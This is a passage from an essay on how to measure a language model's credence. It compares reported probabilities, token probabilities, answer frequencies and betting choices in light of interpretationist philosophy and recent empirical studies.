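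An agent that reports random numbers and makes random choices would also meet the first requirement. They therefore add a second: as the reported probability of illness rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. They prove that an agent meets both requirements exactly when its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some near-rational agent whose credences are the reported probabilities. This doesn't prove that the reports are sincere, because a sophisticated enough liar could also meet both requirements.

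They tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, running GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. The models reported probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations, and they could defer instead of giving a diagnosis.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted the outcome from the reported probability, then added the model's choice as a second predictor. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama and between 4.9% and 6.2% for the other models, which is why Yamin and colleagues call the failures small in the strongest models. But the reduction varied widely between tasks, and for heart disease it was 18.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek R1.

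The models did better on the second requirement. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the reported probability rose. In six others, the results were compatible with no shift in some part of the range. In the remaining one, Llama on fever, choices shifted partly in the wrong direction.

A model can fail the first test even if its reports are about the belief that guides its choices. If each report equals that belief plus random error, a choice made in another conversation gives further information about the belief, and so about the outcome. In Smolin and Wilder's data, where the inferred belief draws on all 16 responses, capable models' choices carried little extra information about the outcome. They used a different measure and different cases, but we would expect this result if noise in single reports causes many of the failures.

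Yamin and colleagues also found that a model can use its probabilities in making choices even when those probabilities are incoherent. They asked models for the probability of a disease, then for its probability given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and for the probability of each value. By the law of total probability, the weighted average of the conditional answers should equal the original one. The models usually missed by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well on this one.

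### Comparing candidates in the same model

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared the coherence of the normalised yes-probability and the reported probability in one model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, a premise may entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. They asked the model whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply, so the two probabilities of "yes" for each label should sum to 1.

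| For 480 pairs of questions | Yes-probability | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum of the two answers | .736 | 1.054 |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | .293 | .122 |
| Both answers below .5 | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Both answers above .5 | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |

The reported probabilities were more coherent, and the two measures erred in opposite directions. On average, the model gave "the label is entailment" a yes-probability of .11 and "the label is not entailment" only .42. These low yes-probabilities fit Braun's finding that models tend to reject whatever a question asserts.

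Some of the reported probabilities' advantage may come from rounding. About 70% of them were .05 or .95, which add up to exactly 1 when a statement gets one and its negation gets the other. The sums were usually close to 1, but the errors were large when they occurred.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and its sums missed 1 by only .064 on average. But when they asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14. They point out that coherence alone proves little. A system that gave every label ⅓ and every negation ⅔ would satisfy all their rules even if it had no information about the items.

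Coherence also varies between models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a proposition and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. But Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) among the evidence that models' probabilistic beliefs violate the axioms.

A credence should also respond to evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, questions together with passages of varying quality. They measured confidence by asking the models to report it, by token probability and by sampling several answers. Passages that supported the correct answer raised all three measures. The researchers then compared stronger and weaker passages that all contained the correct answer. The stronger ones, for example, came from a better source or described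 a controlled experiment instead of a casual observation. Reported and sampled confidence were higher after the stronger passages, but token probability was not reliably higher.

One possible explanation is that a model can copy the answer from the passage, which would make the answer's words highly probable whether they came from a scientific journal or an anonymous post. But this doesn't explain why sampled confidence behaved differently, since with plain sampling an answer's frequency converges on its probability. The two measures can differ only by chance or because of differences in the prompts, the sampling settings or how answers are counted. The result is therefore better evidence for reported confidence than for frequency as a separate candidate.

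The measures ranked differently when models were tested with irrelevant passages. Such passages should leave a credence unchanged, but they lowered reported confidence and token probability, while sampled confidence was more stable. For instance, GPT-4o's average reported confidence on science questions fell from .925 to .861. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because the passages also made the models' answers less accurate.

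Another problem with using these averages to test changes of belief is that Kim and colleagues measured a model's confidence in whichever answer it gave. Suppose a model is 80% confident that 391 is not prime, reads a misleading passage, and becomes 80% confident that it is prime. Its confidence in its answer is .8 both times, though its credence that 391 is prime has risen from .2 to .8. To test whether a credence responds to evidence, one has to measure the model's confidence in the same proposition before and after it sees the evidence.

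### Resistance to revision

Two people can have the same credence and differ in how easily new evidence would change it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and another knows nothing about the coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely. Both have a credence of .5 that the next toss will be heads. If they then see five tosses land heads, the first person's credence rises to about .502 and the second person's to about .857.

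Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of difference. They took the other statements in a set that a model doesn't reject and supposed each of them to be true in turn. The stability of a belief $P$ is the share of these statements $x$ for which the probability of $P$ stays above a threshold $t$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

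In their example, a model gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Supposing that Oslo is in Sweden should make the model abandon its belief that Oslo is in Norway, so that belief is less stable than its belief about Paris.

The researchers estimated the probabilities with probes on the internal states of 12 models. For the probability of $P$ given $x$, they gave the model the sentence "Given $x$, $P$" and applied a probe to the resulting internal state. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability for the typical model. They then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation and compared how much beliefs with similar probabilities moved. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average.

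Yamin and colleagues point out a weakness in using probes to measure belief. Researchers often train probes on statements already labelled true or false, so a probe's output may reflect information from the labels that the model doesn't use. Dies and colleagues also found that different models tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs, but they acknowledge that this could be due to the statements or the method of measurement rather than how each model's beliefs are connected. Still, the link with behaviour under challenge suggests that the probes detected something that affects the models' answers.

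The person who has seen 1,000 tosses is no more confident of heads than the other person, so stability is not another candidate for the credence. The two people differ in their conditional credences, that is, in how confident they would be after learning various things. So even if one of the candidates is a model's credence in a proposition, it leaves out part of what people mean when they call a belief strong.

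### A bet that would separate the candidates

Smolin and Wilder, like Yamin and colleagues, compared models' choices only with beliefs that the models stated or that the researchers inferred from the models' responses. Neither team tested how well the yes-probability, the probability of a sentence, the answer frequency or the marginal answer probability predicts a model's choices. Smolin and Wilder's method could be extended to test this by predicting the same decisions from each of these quantities in turn.

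The 391 example shows what such a test could reveal. Suppose the model reasons before deciding whether to bet. Suppose also that its credence afterwards is .01 in the 80% of chains that find the factors and .90 in the others. A credence of .01 is too low for any of the four bets, and .90 is high enough for all of them.

| Gain if 391 is prime | Credence of .643 | Credence of .188 | Separate credence after each chain |
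|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | accepts | declines | accepts 20% of the time |
| 4 points | accepts | declines | accepts 20% of the time |
| 9 points | accepts | accepts | accepts 20% of the time |
| 19 points | accepts | accepts | accepts 20% of the time |

An agent with a single credence of .188 would accept more often as the possible gain rose, even if its choices were somewhat random. If the model accepted 20% of the time whatever the gain, the credence at the end of each chain would guide that choice, not the average over chains. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since Smolin and Wilder found that answers depend only partly on the chain. An experimenter should also have the model bet without first reasoning, because .643 might then predict its choices best.

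## Does interpretationism pick out one number or leave a convention?

If that experiment showed that one candidate predicts a model's bets better than any other, an interpretationist would have good reason to call it the model's credence. But other numbers would predict the same bets equally well if we also changed the rule that connects credences with choices. Unless something about the model favours one of these numbers, the choice between them is a convention, like the choice between metres and feet.

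### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) called the person to be interpreted Karl. The interpreter starts from the physical facts about Karl, which include the masses and charges of the particles in his body, his history, and what he would do in other circumstances.

Many assignments of beliefs and desires would fit Karl's movements, so Lewis added constraints. Karl's beliefs and desires should make his actions reasonable. If he raises his arm, for example, he should want something that he believes raising it will achieve. His beliefs and desires should also be roughly the ones we would have in his place, and further constraints link them to the meanings of his sentences.

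Daniel Dennett's later version, the intentional stance, is closer to Davidson's, which relies on behaviour alone. On Dennett's view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them predicts its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder quote nearly the same standard from Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025), where the test is whether the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain attitudes predicts its actions "sufficiently well".

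On all these versions, a number counts as a credence only if treating it as one makes sense of what the model does. It isn't enough that engineers call the number a probability, or that it belongs to a set of positive numbers that sum to 1. Language models compute many such sets. While processing the word "prime", for instance, a model uses a softmax to calculate how much weight to give each earlier token. Nobody would take a weight of .3 on "391" for a credence of .3. Next-token probabilities look more promising, but they have to meet the same condition. The best interpretation might even assign a credence of .2 to "391 is prime" when none of the candidate numbers equals .2.

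Interpretationism needs behaviour that beliefs and desires can explain. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the crucial issue for language models is whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. They find the way models play games to be suggestive but not decisive evidence. A base model that continues a horoscope as readily as an astronomy textbook may have no stable goals. If so, an interpretationist has little basis for assigning it credences, however precise its token probabilities are.

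It also matters how much behaviour the interpreter considers. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl, the person being interpreted, is a member of a kind. A conversation with a language model also belongs to a kind, which includes all the other conversations with the same weights. If a chain of reasoning leaves the model in a certain state, we can look at what that state leads to in thousands of other runs before we decide what the model believes in this one.

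### What choices leave open

Decision theorists have made the demand for reasonable actions precise in representation theorems, the best known of which is Savage's. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explain that if a person's preferences meet such a theorem's conditions, only one probability function can represent her as maximising expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, because doubling every utility or adding 5 to each changes none of her choices.

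An interpretationist seems to need an agent's choices to determine the agent's credences. But those choices pick out a unique probability function only if we assume that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world is actual.

Suppose a woman has a credence of .5 that prices will double by next year. Someone offers her a bet that pays $100 next year if they do. The $100 would then be worth $50 in today's money, so the bet is worth $25 to her on average. Each dollar she pays for it would otherwise have been worth either a full dollar or 50 cents next year, so it costs her 75 cents on average. She should therefore pay at most $33.33. The betting link then gives her a credence of .333, but her credence is .5.

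No Dutch book would reveal the mistake, because she would pay up to $66.67 for the opposite bet, so her two prices add up to $100, as coherence requires.

In general, if $p(s)$ is her credence in state $s$ and $u(x)$ the utility of outcome $x$, we can replace $p$ with almost any other probability function $c$ and adjust the utilities to match:

$$p(s)\,u(x) = c(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{c(s)}\,u(x)\right]$$

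Her choices depend only on the product, so they cannot tell us how to divide it into credence and utility. The new credences can even rank the possibilities differently. In the example of the anonymous pamphlet, these two interpretations predict the same choice between any two bets:

| | Ann wrote it | Bea wrote it | Carl wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence on the first interpretation | .5 | .3 | .2 |
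| Value of a point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credence on the second interpretation | .2 | .3 | .5 |
| Value of a point | 2.5 | 1 | .4 |

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, found another gap in the argument from choices to credences. Savage assumed that people maximise expected utility. Without that assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. Zynda's example multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, so degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. A credence of .188 that 391 is prime becomes 2.692, and a credence of .812 that it isn't becomes 8.308. If the believer subtracts 1 from each number before weighing the payoffs, all choices stay the same.

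Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if someone's preferences fit exactly one probability function, it doesn't follow that this function describes her beliefs. They point out that one can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise objects that representation theorems don't show that the constructed function matches anyone's degrees of belief.

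In Meacham and Weisberg's main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that one plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants to endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem derives credences from preferences, so it assigns him the credences he had before the blow instead of the ones he has now.

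Holmes's preferences here include all his dispositions to act, so no further bet would reveal the change, and Davidson's interpreter would say that his beliefs are the same as before. Anyone who disagrees has to appeal to facts about his brain. One could build a similar case with a language model by altering its internal estimate of how likely a patient is to be ill, then adjusting the later layers so that every output stays the same.

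In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek go further and treat credence as a primitive notion, which we understand through its many connections with evidence, chance and action without needing to define it by any one of them. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences but still has opinions about the view in front of him. If they are right, a base model without goals could have credences too. But taking credence as primitive doesn't tell us which candidate measures it when the candidates differ.

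### From random choices to a credence

Savage's theorem is about an agent with fixed preferences, whereas language models choose partly at random. Suppose a model gets something out of a correct answer, worth $k$, and nothing out of a wrong one. If its choices follow a softmax of expected value and its credence in the proposition is $c$, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \frac{k}{\beta}\,(2c-1)$$

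As before, $\beta$ sets how random the choices are. Doubling both $k$ and $\beta$ doesn't change how likely each answer is, so we can't tell from the model's answers whether it cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares little and chooses carefully.

For yes-or-no answers, this makes the credence unknown too. In the 391 example, the model says "yes" 64.3% of the time, so the log-odds of "yes" are .588. The credence is .794 if $k/\beta$ is 1, .647 if it is 2, and .529 if it is 10. Without knowing $k/\beta$, the credence could be any value above .5. We can conclude only that if $k/\beta$ is the same for every question, a proposition with a higher yes-probability has a higher credence.

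Bets with different payoffs solve this part of the problem. With $k$ now standing for the value of a point, the formula for a bet that gains $r$ points or loses one becomes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{decline})} = \frac{k}{\beta}\,\big(c\,r - (1-c)\big)$$

Suppose the model accepts the bet 29.5% of the time when the gain is 2 points and 85.3% of the time when it is 9 points. The log-odds of accepting are −.872 and 1.76, so each additional point adds .376, and at a gain of zero the log-odds would be −1.624. The ratio of .376 to 1.624 is the model's odds that 391 is prime, which gives a credence of .188. We still can't separate $k$ from $\beta$, but both cancel out of the ratio.

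But the calculation assumes that a point is worth the same to the model whether or not 391 is prime. If it were worth twice as much when 391 is prime, the same choices would imply a credence of .104. In practice, developers might train a medical assistant to be especially careful not to miss a disease. If points then counted for more to it when a patient was ill, the assistant's bets would make it look more confident of illness than it is.

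### Tying the scale to something

Smolin and Wilder had to settle the scale of the hidden belief $z$ that they inferred from a model's answers. In their statistical model, the log-odds of a decision are $a + bL$, where $L$ is the log-odds of $z$. For any positive $k$ and any $m$, we could replace $L$ with $L' = kL + m$ and write

$$a + bL = \left(a - \frac{bm}{k}\right) + \frac{b}{k}\,L'$$

The new formula has the same form and predicts the same decisions, as long as we also adjust the assumed distribution of beliefs across cases. So the decisions alone don't determine either the zero or the unit of the log-odds scale. Changing the temperature is the special case in which $m$ is 0 and $k$ is $1/T$.

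Smolin and Wilder close this gap by stipulating that $z$ equals the average probability the model would report. If a model's reports about a patient would average 12%, its hidden belief is .12. They could have tied the scale to something else, so up to this point the scale is a convention.

The bets provide a second way to fix the scale, because their odds imply thresholds for accepting them. Smolin and Wilder didn't build these thresholds into their statistical model. They estimated the value of $z$ at which each language model was equally likely to accept or decline a bet, and compared it with the threshold implied by the odds. They plotted the results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The estimates were closest to the implied thresholds for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three.

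Here is what a mismatch could look like, in an invented example:

| Gain if the patient is ill | Threshold implied by the odds | Average report at which the model is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | 41.4% |
| 4 points | 20% | 33.3% |
| 9 points | 10% | 25% |
| 19 points | 5% | 18.7% |

For this model, squaring the odds in its reports gives the odds at which it bets. A report of 25% corresponds to a betting credence of 10%, and the two scales differ by a temperature of 0.5. We could use either scale, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models are harder to describe because their thresholds also depended on the framing, so each framing would give its own scale. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

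Evidence of known strength provides a third way to fix the unit, and it doesn't involve payoffs. By Bayes' rule, one multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true to how likely it is if it's false. If a test result is four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, a credence of .2 that a patient is ill should rise to .5, since the odds go from 1 to 4 to even. At T = 2, the same two credences become .333 and .5. The odds have then only doubled, which is the wrong response to that result. (This fixes the unit but not the zero, because adding a constant to all the log-odds leaves the size of the change as it was.)

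Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models revise probabilities in this way. In one task, models had to identify fictional proteins from the results of experiments. The names were invented and the probabilities randomly generated, so the models couldn't rely on memory. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when an exact solution existed, and approximated them well in harder cases if they could run code.

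### Does agreement make the scale real?

In the strongest models, reports roughly agree with bets, and changes in reports agree with Bayes' rule. We would not expect this much agreement if the scale were merely a convention. No experiment can show that we were wrong to define a certain length as a metre. But when Smolin and Wilder tied $z$ to the reports, the bets could have implied a different scale, as they did for weaker models.

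The agreement may only reflect arithmetic, since a model can write down a probability and compare it with the threshold. In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, the researchers supplied the starting probabilities, so the test shows more about how models calculate with probabilities than about opinions they already had.

This objection is weak on an interpretationist view. A person who writes down a risk of 12%, calculates that a bet is worth taking and stakes money on it also has a credence of about .12. The arithmetic explains why the model's reports and bets agree, which would be an odd reason to reject the interpretation. It does suggest that the scale applies to the model after it has reasoned, and it is little help in finding the right temperature for an immediate "yes".

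A more serious worry is that the model might misuse percentages. Suppose it said "25%" whenever it had a credence of 10%, and also read "25%" in a prompt as 10%. Its reports would agree with its decisions about stated cut-offs, since both involve percentages. Its bets would reveal the error, because their payoffs are in points. So agreement with the bets is better evidence that the reports match the model's credences than agreement with the cut-offs is.

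Comparing the model's bets with its reports also gives some evidence about whether its utilities depend on the state. If points were worth more to the model when a patient is ill, its bets would shift but its reports might not, so the two could disagree. Agreement therefore favours the simple interpretation, on which the reported number is the credence and a point is always worth the same, but doesn't prove it, since training could have distorted the reports by the same amount as the bets.

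### Which differences are only a matter of units?

Davidson compared the choice between equally good interpretations to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison works well for Zynda's scale from 1 to 10. According to Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Hájek replied to Zynda that a function that breaks the axioms isn't a probability function. Elliott accepts this but thinks it misses the point, because a credence is a psychological state, not a function, and we can describe one state with different numbers, just as we can describe a length in metres or inches.

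Elliott goes further and argues that two scales can describe the same thing even when they look very different. We usually add the lengths of two rods to get their combined length, but we could instead assign each rod the number $10^x$, where $x$ is its length in metres, and multiply. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it is stretched. On the new scale, a distance of zero gets the number 1, so the old formula would give a force even when the spring is at rest. The spring itself hasn't changed, so we would only need to rewrite the formula to fit the new scale.

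Dividing log-odds by a temperature is a change of this kind only if we change the decision rule to match. Suppose we offer the model in the 391 example a bet that gains .6 points if 391 is prime and loses one point otherwise. Under the ordinary decision rule, it should accept only if its credence is above .625. Its credence is .643 at T = 1, so it should accept, but .573 at T = 2, so it should decline. Choosing between T = 1 and T = 2 is therefore like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit only if we add that a believer measured at T = 2 squares the odds before betting. People who rescale a model's probabilities usually keep the ordinary rule, so they are making a claim that the model's bets could refute.

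Even a matching change in the rule doesn't always make two descriptions equivalent. In the invented table, the model is indifferent to a 9-point bet when it reports 25%. We could say that its credence is .10 and its reports are too high, or that its credence is .25 but it dislikes risk and so gives the chance of winning less weight than its credence. Economists call theories with such weights rank-dependent. On Elliott's account, the usual reading of these theories makes the two descriptions different, because only the second attributes caution to the model. We could test the two descriptions by posing the same problem without gambling, for example as a decision about screening a patient. If the mismatch between the model's reports and choices disappears, caution about bets is the better explanation.

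Zynda concluded that only the ranking of propositions by confidence is real, because his rival scales share nothing else. Elliott rejects this conclusion. The scale from 1 to 10 and the ordinary one aren't both additive, but the same is true of the two scales for rods, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about whether one rod is twice as long as another.

### Changes of ranking

A change of unit never changes which of two things is longer. Many of the disagreements between the candidates fail this test.

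Suppose that the model gives "Ann wrote the pamphlet" a probability of .5, with or without reasoning. Its immediate answer probability for "391 is prime" is higher, at .643. Changing the temperature doesn't affect this order, because .5 stays at .5 and .643 stays above it. But the marginal answer probability for "391 is prime" is .188, which is below .5, so no conversion could make these two candidates agree.

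Length normalisation can also change a ranking, for example by raising an answer with probability .4 above one with probability .6. Rewording a question can change it too, if the model responds to the new wording differently for different propositions. In the pamphlet example, one interpretation gives .5 to Ann and the other gives .5 to Carl, and they differ on which of the two people the model suspects more. Elliott proves that these interpretations don't count as two notations for the same state, even though they fit the same choices.

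Temperature itself belongs on this list when we apply it to single tokens. Suppose a model answers one question with "Yes" (probability .27), "yes" (.27) or "No" (.30), and another with "Yes" (.50) or "No" (.30). At T = 1, the normalised yes-probabilities are .643 and .625. If we rescale the tokens to T = 0.5 and then normalise, they become .618 and .735, which reverses the ranking. Rescaling is sure to preserve the ranking only if we add up the affirmative answers first.

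An interpretationist can't treat the differences between these candidates as matters of convention. If the candidates rank two propositions differently, they predict that the model will bet on different propositions when offered the same odds on each, and we can offer the model that choice. The exception is the pamphlet example, where the two interpretations agree about every bet.

### When several interpretations fit

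Lewis thought that exceptions of this kind were only apparent. If two really different interpretations met all the constraints perfectly, he thought, we must have overlooked a constraint. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he proposed adding the constraint that we should prefer interpretations that assign attitudes involving natural properties. Some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things.

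This helps with the pamphlet, because a desire for points is simpler than a desire for points that are worth two and a half times as much if Ann was the author. Charity also favours the simpler desire, unless the model's training gave it a reason to care who wrote the pamphlet. It doesn't help much with temperature, since the value 1 is only a convention. Naturalness may also favour adding credences over multiplying them, but if Elliott is right, that only selects the more convenient notation.

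A pluralist would use whichever number suits the purpose instead of settling on one. Token probabilities predict what the model will write next, fitted probabilities predict how often it will be right, and its reports predict its decisions. Chalmers leaves room for something like this when he suggests that familiar attitudes such as belief may need refining for AI, and that researchers might design more precise replacements. Pluralism is sensible advice for an engineer but less satisfying as an answer about credence, because a forecast of the model's success and a forecast of its next word do not both measure how strongly it believes something. Pluralism is more plausible for candidates that play similar roles, such as credences before and after reasoning, which describe the model at different times.

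If reports and bets disagree, one could also say that the credence is a range. The model in the invented table reports 25% but has a betting credence of 10%, so its credence might be "between .10 and .25", which philosophers call an imprecise credence. But the model might instead have a precise credence that the two methods measure differently. To test this, an experimenter could separately offer the model two bets, one that gains 5 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, and one that loses 5 if the patient is ill and gains 1 otherwise. A believer with a precise credence above or below one in six (about .167) should accept one of the bets. A cautious believer whose credence ranges from .10 to .25 would decline both, since neither is favourable across the whole range. A believer who simply dislikes bets might also decline both, so the experimenter should try other framings too.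 If the model usually accepts one of the two, the range describes our uncertainty about what its credence is.

The last option is that there is no fact about which number is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this idea to W. V. Quine, who held that there is never a single correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that our concepts don't determinately apply to them. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could be equally good and that nothing deeper would then decide between them.

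This is the most plausible view of the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study, but some facts about their confidence may still be determinate. If a model's reports, bets and screening decisions all treat one patient as more likely to be ill than another, then it is more confident that the first patient is ill, even if no fact settles whether its credence in that is .10 or .25. For the strongest models, the different ways of fixing the scale leave much less indeterminacy, at least in the kinds of decision that Smolin and Wilder tested.

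### Looking inside

Chalmers recommends using more evidence. In his version of the project, which he calls computational interpretation, the interpreter knows the model's structure, weights, activations and training history as well as its behaviour. He notes that theories that derive a state's content only from its use often leave several interpretations open, and he describes a growing tendency to combine such theories with information about what causes the state.

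His examples include a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found activity in the network that tracked the colour of the piece on each square. When they altered this activity as if a black piece had turned white, the network's moves suited the altered board.

One could do the same for credence. Suppose researchers find activity that seems to encode how likely a patient is to be ill, and they increase it until the model's reports rise from 20% to 50%. If the activity encodes the model's credence, the model's bets should change too. It should at first be indifferent to a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, and after the change it should be indifferent to a bet that gains 1 or loses 1. If only the reports changed, the activity would be about what the model writes rather than what it believes. The same method could show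 whether a network weighs points differently depending on whether the patient is ill, which its bets alone can't show. It would also distinguish Holmes before the blow from Holmes after it.

Facts about a network's internals can narrow down which quantity we should put on a scale, but they wouldn't remove the need to choose the scale. An activation of 3.2 isn't a probability of anything until we know which reports, bets or responses to evidence go with it. Even if researchers discovered that the network stores and adds log-odds, Elliott would regard this as one way of having ordinary credences, because multiplying probabilities by utilities is only one procedure that could produce the right choices.

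### What researchers can get

In practice, researchers often use the number they have access to. Even companies that reveal token probabilities may not reveal all of them. Thelwall and Yang could get probabilities for only the five most probable tokens at each position from ChatGPT, which was enough for scores from one to four stars. For the question about 391, the top five might be "Yes", "yes", "Sure", "Probably" and "Absolutely". Without a probability for "No", one couldn't calculate a normalised yes-probability.

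A reasoning model's token probabilities for its final answer are often too close to 0 or 1 to be useful, so researchers ask the model to report its confidence instead. Smolin and Wilder chose reports for their experiment on reasoning chains partly because a report takes few tokens. Filbry and colleagues mention both written reports and token probabilities as ways to obtain a model's beliefs, and use the same symbol for the result of either.

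The numbers aren't interchangeable, though. When Thelwall and Yang had ChatGPT 4o-mini rate journal articles, averages weighted by token probability matched an independent indicator of quality slightly better than its plain scores did. Averages based on the percentages it reported did substantially worse, although the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study gave far more informative reports. Still, two laboratories studying the same model, one with access to its token probabilities and the other only to its reports, could reach opposite conclusions about which of two propositions it finds more likely, and a difference in units would not explain their disagreement.
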